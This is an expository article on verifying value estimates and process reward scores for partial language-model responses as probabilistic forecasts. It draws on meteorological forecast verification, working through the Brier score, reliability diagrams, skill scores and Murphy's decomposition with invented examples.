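# Verifying intermediate value estimates in language model generation as probabilistic forecasts

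## What is being forecast when an unfinished response is scored?

A value estimate predicts how well a language model's response will turn out. A second model makes the estimate while the first is still writing. Developers use these estimates in training to work out which parts of a response deserve credit, and at run time to steer the language model towards better answers or abandon attempts that look likely to fail. Each estimate is a forecast, because it attaches a number to an event that has not happened yet. Meteorologists have a branch of research, forecast verification, that studies how far such numbers can be trusted. Applying its methods to an unfinished response requires an exact definition of what is being forecast.

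A language model writes one token, which is a word or piece of a word, at a time. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a special token that ends the response. The *prefix* is the prompt plus the response so far. The *base model* is the language model that writes the response when nothing guides it. Because tokens are drawn at random, one prefix can lead to many different endings. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, represent these possibilities as a tree, with a prefix at every branching point and a finished response at every leaf.

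The *reward* is the score that a finished response receives. For a mathematics problem, a program can compare the final answer with the known one and give 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. Helpfulness can't be checked that way, so developers train a reward model, a separate network that learns from human judgments of which of two responses is better and then gives any response a graded score. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) sets the reward to zero at every token except the last, so a forecast is useful because the response receives no informative reward until it is finished.

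### The value of a prefix

The quantity to forecast is the *value* of the prefix:

$$V(\text{prefix}) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward} \mid \text{prefix},\ \text{model that continues it}]$$

The quantity being forecast is the average score the stated model would get if it finished the response from this prefix many times. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the value function as "How much reward remains from here?" Because the whole reward arrives at the end, all of it still remains when the response is unfinished.

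When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average is 1 × P(pass) + 0 × P(fail) = P(pass), so the value is the probability that a continuation succeeds. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same identity. With a graded reward, the average alone doesn't show how likely each reward is. A value of 0.5 might mean that every ending earns 0.5, or that half of them earn 1 and half earn 0.

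The value and the value estimate are different things, and they are easy to confuse. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model working on an equation correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 and then wrongly added that the only solution is x = 0. The researchers sampled *rollouts*, complete continuations generated only to see what reward they earn, from before and after the false claim. The value fell by 0.992, from near-certain success to near-certain failure, while the value network's estimate rose by 0.036 across the same sentence.

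The condition after the bar in the formula matters because the value of a prefix depends on which model completes it. A strong model may succeed from a muddled prefix where a weak model would fail, so the prefix has no definite value until the model is specified. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chance of success depends on both the model and the inference method, and that neither is an input to a process reward model, a common kind of estimator that scores each step of a partial solution.

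### One solution, three lead times

Suppose the prompt is "Pens cost 3 dollars each, and an order of more than five pens gets 2 dollars off. What do seven pens cost?" The base model answers in three sentences. It multiplies 7 by 3 to get 21, subtracts the discount, and states the answer, 19.

Suppose also that the base model gets the multiplication right in 90% of attempts and applies the discount in 80% of those. It makes no other mistakes and never corrects an error. The value of the prompt alone is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The value is 0.80 after a correct first sentence and 1 after a correct second sentence. The table compares these values with the estimates of an imperfect forecaster. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

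| Prefix | Sentences still unwritten | Value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 3 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Prompt and "7 × 3 = 21" | 2 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| The same, and "21 − 2 = 19" | 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The second column gives the *lead time*, which is how much of the response is still unwritten when the forecaster makes the estimate. Researchers can count it in tokens or steps. Here it shrinks from three sentences to one, and the value moves towards 1 as fewer chances for error remain.

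This response passes, so the outcome for all three rows is a reward of 1. That one outcome is not enough to judge whether 0.80 was a good forecast for the prompt. A forecast of 0.72 would have matched the true probability of passing exactly, even though it is further from 1.

### The parallel with weather forecasting

Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, imagined a forecaster who predicts on each day of the week whether it will rain on the coming Saturday, giving perhaps 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. Nobody can check Monday's forecast against the outcome until Saturday, but every day in between brings some evidence about it. Sutton called this a multi-step prediction problem and put chess games and elections in the same class. Scoring an unfinished response belongs there too. Sutton was interested in how to train the forecaster, however, which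 is a separate problem from testing its forecasts.

The parts of a weather forecast correspond well to those of a value estimate. Mason and Thomson, in *Weather Forecasts*, define lead time as the gap between making a forecast and the start of the period it covers, so a forecast made at noon for the next afternoon has a lead time of 24 hours. Their "initial conditions", the current weather, correspond to the prefix, and whether it rains on Saturday corresponds to the reward. The atmosphere corresponds to the base model, since both produce the outcome, and the forecasting centre corresponds to the estimator.

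As in weather forecasting, uncertainty about the outcome depends on lead time, here the number of tokens still to be written, but the same number of remaining tokens can leave a great deal of uncertainty or almost none. *Ensemble Forecasting*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), explains that forecast errors grow with lead time, at a rate that depends on the state of the atmosphere. In language models, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, measured how much each reasoning step changed the chance of solving a problem from MATH, a set of competition problems. Most steps changed it little or not at all, but in the solution they illustrate, one step supplies the key insight, and after it the model always finishes correctly.

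One small practical difference is that a forecast for Saturday has a known lead time when it is issued, but nobody knows in advance how long a response will run. An analyst can therefore sort value estimates by exact lead time only after the response has ended.

The parallel with weather forecasting weakens more seriously over initial conditions. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences in today's conditions grow large later, and Mason and Thomson name poor knowledge of the current weather as the main reason forecasts fail. Forecasting centres therefore run their models from many slightly different starting points. ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble* consists of one control run and 50 others with perturbed initial states and model physics, reaching 15 days ahead. All 51 are simulations of an atmosphere that follows only one course.

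A language model's prefix is a string of text, so the forecaster knows it exactly, and anyone with access to the model can restart it from that string as often as they like. Kazemnejad and colleagues rely on this in their method, which feeds the partial text back in, samples several rollouts, and averages their rewards. These rollouts come from the language model itself, whereas a weather ensemble comes from a simulation of the atmosphere. The average is therefore an unbiased measurement of the value, and its precision is limited only by the number of rollouts. For a pass-or-fail reward with $K$ independent rollouts, the standard error is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/K}$. At a value of 0.72, this is about 0.16 with eight rollouts and 0.045 with a hundred.

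Mason and Thomson note that nobody can meaningfully verify a single probability forecast. A 70% forecast of rain is compatible with both rain and no rain, so meteorologists have to pool many occasions. With a language model, a researcher can test a single estimate by sampling repeatedly from the same prefix. If the estimate was 0.80, roughly eighty of a hundred sampled endings should pass. The endings have to come from the same model with the same sampling settings, or their pass rate will estimate a different value.

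Rollouts give good estimates, but forecasts are useful because they take much less computation. Choosing among eight candidates for each of twenty sentences, with a hundred rollouts per candidate, would take 16,000 completions to produce one response. A trained estimator replaces each batch of rollouts with a single quick estimate.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

Unlike a rain forecast, a value estimate is often used to change the outcome it predicts, through *guided decoding*. In one common form, the base model writes several candidate continuations of a few tokens or a sentence each, the estimator scores the prefix that each would produce, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one and repeats the process from there. Another form works at every token, making tokens that lead to high-scoring prefixes more likely and the rest less likely. Other methods keep several prefixes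 at once and devote more computation to the promising ones. None of these methods changes the base model. Guided decoding is attractive because it can be efficient. Mudgal and colleagues, choosing block by block, matched the reward of picking the best from a set of complete responses while using up to ten times fewer candidates.

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, recount Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy it describes, unlike a forecast of natural events. They also describe a later distinction between private predictions, which have no effect on events, and public ones, which can. By this distinction, a value estimate is private if it is only logged, and becomes public once a decoder acts on it.

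The pen problem shows how much difference that makes. Suppose the software draws two candidates for each sentence and uses a perfect estimator to keep the better one. Both candidates get the multiplication wrong only 1% of the time, and both omit the discount only 4% of the time, so the success rate rises to 0.99 × 0.96, or about 0.95. The perfect forecast for the prompt was 0.72. Comparing that forecast with the guided results would make the estimator look far too pessimistic, even though its forecast was correct for unguided sampling.

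*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that a forecast which influences its own target may have no correct answer. A conditional forecast can avoid this problem if the condition captures every way the forecast affects the outcome. For example, climate projections predict temperatures given a scenario for air pollution. The value of a prefix is similarly conditional, because it is the success rate given that the base model writes the rest unguided. This condition keeps the value well defined during guided decoding, but the guided responses are no longer a fair sample for checking it.

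### Why a good average score is not enough

Mason and Thomson warn that a forecaster who predicts no rain every day in a desert will nearly always be correct but will be useless. Similarly, on a set of easy problems that the base model solves 95% of the time, an estimator that outputs 0.95 for every prefix would have a small average error but would not help a decoder choose between two continuations.

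What counts as a good estimate also depends on the job. Park and colleagues observe that ranking candidates needs only the right order, so an estimator can inflate every number and still pick the same winners. Hariri and colleagues go further and say that, for deciding which prefixes to prune, the order among competing attempts at the same problem often matters more than calibration across all problems. Order is not enough for deciding how much computation to spend. If each complete attempt from a prefix succeeds with probability $p$, Park and colleagues show that the number of attempts needed to get at least one success with probability $C$ is

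$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. To be 95% sure of a correct answer when $p$ is 0.5 takes five attempts. If the estimator says 0.5 and the truth is 0.1, the right number is 29, and the five attempts that the system actually makes will contain a correct answer only 41% of the time. Park and colleagues found errors in this direction, with process reward models often overestimating the chance of success, especially for weaker models and harder problems.

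Averages can also hide errors that depend on lead time. In the table for the pen problem, the three estimates and the three values both average 0.84, so a check that pooled all the prefixes and compared the averages would find no bias, although the earliest estimate is 0.08 too high and the latest is 0.10 too low. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) raises the issue for diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once and, in this study, write their answers in blocks. The paper forecasts success at 20,744 block boundaries in solutions to school-level arithmetic problems, and cautions that one correction curve for all the boundaries does not guarantee calibration at each block. Errors like those in the table would matter little to a decoder that only compares prefixes of equal length, but they would mislead a search that always extends the highest-scoring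 prefix of any length, because it would score barely started attempts too high and nearly finished ones too low.

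## Which outcome does each kind of score predict?

The first estimate in the pen problem was 0.08 too high if it was a forecast of the pass rate. But developers use "value" and "process reward" for scores that predict several different things, and a number that is badly wrong as a forecast of one outcome can be exactly right for another.

Suppose a base model has written half of a solution to a hard problem. It has made no mistakes so far, but the difficult part lies ahead. Only 20% of its continuations reach the right answer and earn reward 1, and the rest earn 0. A perfect scorer's output for this prefix depends on what the score measures.

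| What the score stands for | Correct score |
|---|---|
| Average reward of the continuations | 0.20 |
| Exponential value, with β = 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Chance that at least one of eight continuations passes | 0.83 |
| Reward of the best possible continuation | 1 |
| Probability that no step so far is wrong | 1 |
| Output of a reward model that learned only from finished responses | Undefined |

The first five scores are each correct for a different question. A researcher who sampled a hundred continuations would see about twenty passes, which matches only the first score, and might wrongly reject the other four.

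### Training on final rewards

The simplest way to train a value estimator uses only finished texts. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) steers a language model towards text with a chosen attribute, such as formality. To train its classifier, Yang and Klein cut each finished text at every position and gave every prefix the full text's label, 1 if the text had the attribute and 0 if it didn't. The classifier therefore learns to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute, so a prefix can get a high score before it shows any sign of the attribute. In one experiment, the system had to rhyme with "fear" after exactly ten syllables. With three syllables left, it wrote "pretty", which doesn't rhyme but left one syllable for "clear".

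Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, did the same for mathematics. They sampled many solutions to each question, marked each final answer right or wrong, copied that mark to every step of the solution, and minimised the squared error

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\big(f(\text{prefix}_{i,t}) - y_i\big)^2,$$

where $f$ is the estimate after step $t$ of solution $i$, and $y_i$ is that solution's mark.

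The training labels are all zeros and ones, but the loss makes the network's output a probability. In the example, an estimate $v$ has an expected squared error of $0.2(1-v)^2 + 0.8v^2$. The derivative is $2(v-0.2)$, so the best estimate is 0.2. Yu and colleagues prove that, in general, the minimiser for a prefix is the fraction of sampled solutions passing through it that end correctly. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has the same minimiser, but absolute error does not. The expected absolute error here is $0.2 + 0.6v$, which is smallest at zero, so a scorer trained on it would give 0 to a prefix that succeeds one time in five.

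The proof describes an ideal minimum. In practice, a long prefix rarely occurs twice in the training data, so the data usually contains only a single 0 or 1 for it, and the network has to estimate the average from similar prefixes.

The source of the training texts also determines whose average the network learns. Mudgal and colleagues prove that when the base model wrote the training responses, regression on final rewards leads, under regularity assumptions, to a stationary point of the loss that compares estimates with true values. In *FUDGE*, the poetry classifiers meet this condition because they learned from 10 million samples from GPT2-Medium, the same model they later steered. The formality classifier does not, because it learned from a separate collection of English sentences with formality labels and then steered a Spanish-to-English translation model. It estimates how often a text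 in that collection with a given opening is formal, but the translation model might finish the same opening formally much more or much less often.

### Labels from several rollouts

Sampling several rollouts from each step takes more compute but gives a better label than a single outcome. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran eight rollouts from every step of their training solutions and used them to label the step in two ways. The soft label is the proportion of the eight that pass, and they fitted it with squared error. The hard label is 1 if any of the eight passes, and they fitted it with cross-entropy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the same two formulas, with cross-entropy as the typical loss for either. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies squared error to language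 models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, with the expected success after each action as the target.

Soft labels train a model to predict the average reward, while hard labels train it to predict the chance that at least one rollout passes. If each rollout passes with probability $p$, the chance of at least one pass in eight is $1-(1-p)^8$, which is 0.83 when $p$ is 0.2 and 0.996 when $p$ is 0.5. A model that learned this target perfectly would give nearly the same score to a prefix that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. The target also depends on the number of rollouts. With sixteen instead of eight, the correct score when $p$ is 0.2 rises to 0.97.

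Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at first found little difference between their hard-label and soft-label models. Both averaged 40.2 at locating errors, and they scored 65.5% and 64.4% respectively at choosing the best of eight solutions. Neither test measures whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% pass rate, so the similar results don't show which model forecasts better.

### Training on the next estimate

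Mudgal and colleagues' second method doesn't wait for the final reward. The training target for an unfinished prefix is the scorer's own output one token later, averaged over every token the base model might write next:

$$\text{target}(\text{prefix}) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid \text{prefix})\, V(\text{prefix} + z).$$

Here $\pi$ gives the base model's probabilities and $z$ runs over the vocabulary. When the response has ended, the target is the actual reward. The loss is half the squared difference between the estimate and the target, and the software holds the target fixed while it adjusts the estimate. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the term bootstrapping for training an estimate toward a target built from other estimates.

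True values satisfy the equation exactly, because averaging over all endings gives the same result as averaging over the endings that follow each next token and then averaging over the next tokens. The method therefore estimates the same outcome as regression on final rewards. Its advantage is that the training responses can come from any source, since the equation accounts for the base model through $\pi$. Its weakness is that errors in the scorer's current estimates carry over into the training targets. If the next token in the example leads with equal probability to a prefix worth 0.4 or a prefix worth 0, the correct target is 0.2. If the scorer overestimates only the first prefix, at 0.6, the target becomes 0.3, and training moves the earlier estimate towards a number that no observed outcome supports.

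### Giving good endings extra weight

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get a score for every prefix from a model that learns only from finished responses. They define the reward $r$ as β times the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the trained model gives the response, divided by the probability that a frozen reference model gives it. The same calculation on a prefix then yields the exponential value,

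$$q = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the reference model's continuations.

Exponentiating the rewards before averaging makes high rewards count for more, and β controls how much more. With the 0-or-1 reward of the example, $q$ is $0.5 \times \log(0.2e^2 + 0.8)$, or 0.41, at β = 0.5. As β grows, $q$ falls towards the mean of 0.2, and as β shrinks, it rises towards the maximum of 1. At β = 0.05, the setting in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, $q$ would be 0.92.

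The paper argues that $q$ may be more accurate than rollout labels because, when the model seldom samples a correct solution to a difficult problem, hard labels overestimate and soft labels underestimate. The claim about soft labels is mistaken if the quantity being estimated is mean reward. A model that seldom finds the solution has a low mean reward, so soft labels that are low on average are not underestimates.

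The exponential value, rather than the mean, is needed to sample one token at a time from the ideal solution of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train models on people's preferences. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives that solution as the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward.

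Yuan and colleagues' version is still hard to read as a forecast. The trained model's probabilities sum to 1, so the average of the ratio over the reference model's responses is also 1, and the logarithm of that average is 0. The score of a bare prompt is therefore 0 however hard the problem is. Scores of this kind can compare continuations of one prompt without giving the probability that any of them will succeed.

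### The best possible ending

In *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the maximum reward instead of the average. A prefix's score should equal the highest score among its one-token extensions, and applying that rule repeatedly gives the reward of the best completion. They argue against the mean with a small example in which one prefix leads with equal probability to a reward of 6 or −6, and another always leads to 4. The means are 0 and 4, so a decoder that uses means prefers the second prefix and misses the response worth 6. They add that since the base model is what developers want to improve, it makes little sense to use a score that depends on it.

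Whether this objection succeeds depends on how the rest of the text is generated. If the base model finishes unguided, the first prefix earns 0 on average and the second earns 4, so the mean is the right score. If a search can reliably find the good ending, the maximum is right. Guided decoding usually falls between these two cases.

The maximum is even less useful for pass-or-fail rewards. Some string of tokens nearly always leads to the right answer, even from a hopeless prefix, because the text can retract everything and start again. The best possible completion therefore earns 1 from almost every prefix, and the score can't rank them. Rollouts can't properly check the score either, because even a hundred failures wouldn't show that no successful completion exists.

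### Whether the work so far is correct

Human annotators can judge whether a step is right, but they can't easily judge how often a model will succeed from a given point. Many process reward models learn from these step judgments, and their scores describe the text already written. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the term in this sense and notes that other papers use it for models that estimate the chance of a correct final answer. Developers mix the two meanings when they train a model on rollout labels and then use it to find mistakes. *SCAN* (2025) points out that such a model estimates only the completing model's potential to reach the right answer, which can be low even after a correct step.

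Even scores for correctness differ in scope. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), each step's score is the probability that the step contains no error, and the whole solution's score is the product of the step scores. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels prefixes instead. Once a step is wrong, every longer prefix also counts as wrong, so the true label can change only once, from correct to wrong. A value can change even when no step is wrong. In the pen problem, it climbs from 0.72 to 0.80 to 1, while the probability of no mistake so far stays at 1.

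Jia and colleagues train a scorer without step labels. It gives each prefix a probability of containing an error. They average these probabilities, giving the highest ones more weight, and use cross-entropy to compare the average with whether the final answer was wrong. Because training judges the reasoning by the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through a flawed step counts as free of errors.

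Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, try to connect the two kinds of forecast. Their model outputs $h(t)$, the probability that step $t$ goes wrong given that no earlier step did, and the probability of no wrong step up to $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\big(1 - h(k)\big).$$

For a response of $T$ steps that passes, the loss is $-\log S(T)$. For one that fails, it is $-\log(1-S(T))$ plus a term that rewards correctly locating the first wrong step. The paper defines going wrong as entering a state from which the model can't reach the right answer. It describes $\log S(t)$ as the log-likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer, but this is true only at the last step. In the 20% example, nothing has gone wrong yet, so $S(t)$ is 1, although four in five continuations will fail. Before the last step, $S(t)$ is an upper limit on the pass rate. If "wrong" has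 its ordinary meaning, the pass rate can exceed $S(t)$, because a model can notice an error and correct it.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the two outcomes often differ in real solutions. When they kept only the training solutions for which rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was, about 40% remained. They also compared a model trained on 860,000 samples with rollout labels against one trained on 264,000 samples with human labels. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the human-label model scored 56.5 and the rollout-label model 40.1, on a scale that combines accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. At choosing the best of eight finished solutions, the rollout-label model was slightly ahead, with 65.9% against 64.9%. That one-point lead is weak evidence, especially since a plain majority vote scored 66.2%, but the large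 gap on ProcessBench is what one would expect if the two models had learned different targets.

### Reward models applied to fragments

Some decoding methods skip the training of a value estimator and apply an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. Such a model learns from pairs of finished responses through the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big),$$

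where $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. Nothing in this loss involves a fragment. Rashid and colleagues proved in 2024 that a model can therefore minimise it while giving fragments any scores whatever. It could, for instance, give every fragment 0 and every finished response its proper score, and a decoder using it would get no guidance until the last token.

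Real reward models come close to this. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models from seven base models and tested how often they picked which of two responses people had preferred. They were right 84% to 94% of the time with whole responses, but only 48% to 60% of the time with the first half of each, where guessing gives 50%. Some drop in accuracy is unavoidable, since the first half doesn't determine the second. Nikulkov then added two terms to the training loss. One pulls each fragment's score towards the final score (regression on the final reward), and the other pulls it towards the score one token later (bootstrapping). Accuracy at the halfway point rose to between 58% and 89%, with almost no change on whole responses. Together, the two terms give the fragment scores a defined target, the mean final score over continuations like those in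 the training data, although the trained models match it only approximately.

Another remedy, which Rashid and colleagues chose in 2024, is to train on pairs of fragments. The difference between two scores then forecasts which fragment's finished response people would prefer. That outcome can be tested, but it compares two responses and doesn't give either one a value.

### The model that finishes the response

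The mean reward also depends on which model finishes the response. Yuan and colleagues report that, at the same temperature, Mistral 7B solved 9.6% of problems from MATH, Llama 3.1 8B solved 44.6% and Llama 3.1 70B solved 63.2%. Each percentage is the average value, under that model, of the prompts alone, before any response is written. A scorer that receives only the text gives each prompt one number, so its average can match at most one of the three. To be reliable for all of them, it also needs some information about which model is writing.

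Changing the settings of a single model has the same effect. Suppose success in the 20% example depends entirely on the next token, where the right token has probability 0.2 and a wrong one has 0.8. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which lowers the right token's probability to 0.04/0.68, or about 0.06. Always choosing the most likely token lowers it to 0, even though the prefix is the same. Hariri and colleagues note that even the order of two truncation rules can matter, because discarding unlikely tokens by rank and then by total probability may leave a different set than applying the rules in the opposite order. A length limit also changes the value if responses that hit it count as failures.

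*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses separate symbols for these cases. $V$ is the probability that the base model's finished response will be safe, and $V^q$ is the same probability when another policy $q$ writes the rest. The paper proves that if a decoder rejects every token whose true $V$ falls below a threshold, its probability of producing a safe response is at least as high as the base model's at every prefix it can reach.

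From here on, the forecast under test is the mean reward of the responses a named model would write from the prefix under stated sampling settings. This is the right score when a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion. Hariri and colleagues point out that it is not exactly right when a search collects several responses and chooses among them later, because the value of another response depends on the ones already collected.

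The same tests can cover some of the other scores once they are converted to pass rates. With pass-or-fail rewards, an exact exponential value of 0.41 at β = 0.5 corresponds to a pass rate of 0.2, as does an exact hard-label score of 0.83 from eight rollouts. No formula can recover the pass rate from the best possible reward or from the probability of no mistake so far, because either score can be 1 whether the prefix succeeds 20% or 90% of the time.

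## How do meteorologists measure reliability and sharpness?

In this invented example, an estimator scores 100 unfinished responses, each of which will earn a pass-or-fail reward when finished. The estimator uses only three values, to keep the arithmetic short. The base model then finishes each response once, under the sampling settings that the estimates assume.

| Estimate | Prefixes | Passes | Pass rate |
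|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 3 | 0.15 |

Half of the 100 responses pass, so the *base rate*, which meteorologists call the climatology, is 0.5. The estimates are too high in every group, but they rank the groups correctly. Meteorologists measure these two properties separately.

### The reliability diagram

A forecast has good *reliability* if events with a forecast probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Machine-learning researchers call this calibration. The standard check is a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against forecast probability. Reliable forecasts give points on or near the diagonal. The three points here, (0.9, 0.70), (0.5, 0.40) and (0.2, 0.15), all lie below it, which indicates overestimation.

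In practice, value estimates seldom repeat, because a network can output any number between 0 and 1. Researchers therefore usually sort the forecasts into bins and plot one point per bin, but the resulting diagram depends on the choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) drew reliability diagrams for forecasts of rain at Niamey, in Niger, on 86 days in 2016. For one forecasting method, the diagrams with nine, ten and eleven equal bins were drastically different.

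Bins can also hide errors. Suppose prefixes with an estimate of 0.82 pass 98% of the time, and an equal number with an estimate of 0.98 pass 82% of the time. In a bin from 0.8 to 1, the average estimate and the pass rate are both 0.90, so the point falls on the diagonal.

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression to avoid choosing bins by hand. It assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the forecast rises. The algorithm sorts the cases by forecast and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed frequency falls from one to the next, until no such falls remain. Three groups of equal size with pass rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 would become one group at 0.2 and a double-sized one at 0.45. A long flat stretch in the resulting diagram suggests that differences between the forecasts in that range don't correspond to differences in how often the event happens. At Niamey, the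 method merged all the ECMWF ensemble's forecasts between 40% and 81% into a single group, and rain fell on 48% of the days in it.

### The Brier score

A diagram is awkward for ranking estimators, so forecasters also condense the record into one number. Glenn Brier proposed the usual one in 1950. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

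$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast for case $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 or 0. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. In the example, each of the 35 passes in the top group costs 0.01 and each of its 15 failures costs 0.81. The whole table costs 22.6, which gives a Brier score of 0.226. The 15 confident failures account for more than half of it.

The Brier score is a sound choice because it is *proper*. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, define a proper scoring rule as one whose expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. To see that the Brier score qualifies, let an event have probability $p$ and let the forecast be $x$. The expected penalty is

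$$p(1-x)^2 + (1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term on the right is zero only if $x = p$, and the second does not depend on the forecast, so the expected score is lowest when $x = p$. Absolute error lacks this property. As a training loss, it pushed the estimate for a prefix that passes one time in five down to 0, and as a test score it would give the best result to the same wrong estimate.

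The term $p(1-p)$ also means that a perfect estimator doesn't score zero. The prompt of the pen problem has a value of 0.72, so a perfect forecast for it has an expected Brier score of about 0.20. A constant forecast of 0.95 on problems with a 95% pass rate would score about 0.05. Brier scores from easy and hard problem sets are therefore not comparable.

The usual correction is a *skill score*, which compares the forecasts with a simple reference, most often the base rate:

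$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{B}{B_{\text{ref}}}.$$

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the reference, and a negative number is worse. Forecasting the base rate of 0.5 for all 100 prefixes gives a squared error of 0.25 on each, so the estimates in the table have a skill of 1 − 0.226/0.25 = 0.096. Their squared error is just under a tenth lower than the base rate's.

### Other proper scores

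There are many proper scores, and they can rank forecasts differently. The other common one, the logarithmic score, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, so it is infinite if that probability was zero. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) reanalyse a comparison of solar-flare forecasts in which the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But the agency's mean logarithmic score was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587.

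Value estimates taken directly from rollouts would often have the same problem. A prefix with a true pass rate of 0.2 has a 17% chance of producing no passes in eight rollouts. The estimate is then exactly 0, and if the next response passes, the logarithmic score for the whole test is infinite. The Brier score for that case is 1, so it remains usable.

The choice of score also depends on what people will do with the forecast. Suppose the software abandons every response whose estimate is below a threshold θ. The penalty is 2θ for continuing a response that fails and 2(1 − θ) for abandoning one that would have passed, so a high threshold suits a user who mainly wants to avoid wasted computation. Dimitriadis and colleagues (2023) recommend plotting the average penalty against θ in a Murphy curve. The area under the curve is the Brier score, which is therefore an average over all possible thresholds.

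For the 100 prefixes, the average cost at a threshold of 0.6 is 0.30 with the estimates and 0.40 with the base rate. At a threshold of 0.8, it is 0.30 with the estimates and 0.20 with the base rate. No group passes 80% of the time, so the right policy at that threshold is to abandon every prefix. A user following the constant forecast of 0.5 would do that, but a user following the estimates would keep running the top group because its label is 0.9. The estimates do better than the base rate for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.7, worse between 0.7 and 0.9, and the same elsewhere. A user whose threshold is between 0.7 and 0.9 would therefore be worse off using the estimates, even though their overall skill is positive, at 0.096.

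### Murphy's decomposition

An estimator may have a low skill score because it separates good prefixes from bad ones but assigns them the wrong probabilities, or because it can't separate them at all. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to distinguish these two causes by splitting the Brier score into three terms.

Let the forecasts take a few distinct values $P_k$. Write $w_k$ for the share of cases with forecast $P_k$, $f_k$ for the frequency of the event among them, and $\bar o$ for the base rate. Then

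$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar o (1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The reliability term measures how far the forecasts are from the observed frequencies, so despite its name a small value is good. The resolution term measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the base rate, and a large value is good. The uncertainty term depends only on the outcomes.

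The proof takes two steps. Within group $k$, a share $f_k$ of the cases have outcome 1, so the identity for the expected Brier penalty, with $x = P_k$ and $p = f_k$, gives an average squared error of $(P_k - f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$. Averaging over the groups turns the first part into the reliability term. For the second part, note that $\sum_k w_k f_k = \bar o$ and $\sum_k w_k f_k^2 = \bar o^2 + \sum_k w_k (f_k - \bar o)^2$. Hence

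$$\sum_k w_k f_k(1-f_k) = \bar o - \bar o^2 - \sum_k w_k(f_k-\bar o)^2,$$

which is uncertainty minus resolution.

The 100 prefixes give these contributions.

| Estimate | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.0200 | 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.0200 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.0030 | 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.0030 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.05² = 0.0005 | 0.2 × 0.35² = 0.0245 |
| Total | 0.0235 | 0.0475 |

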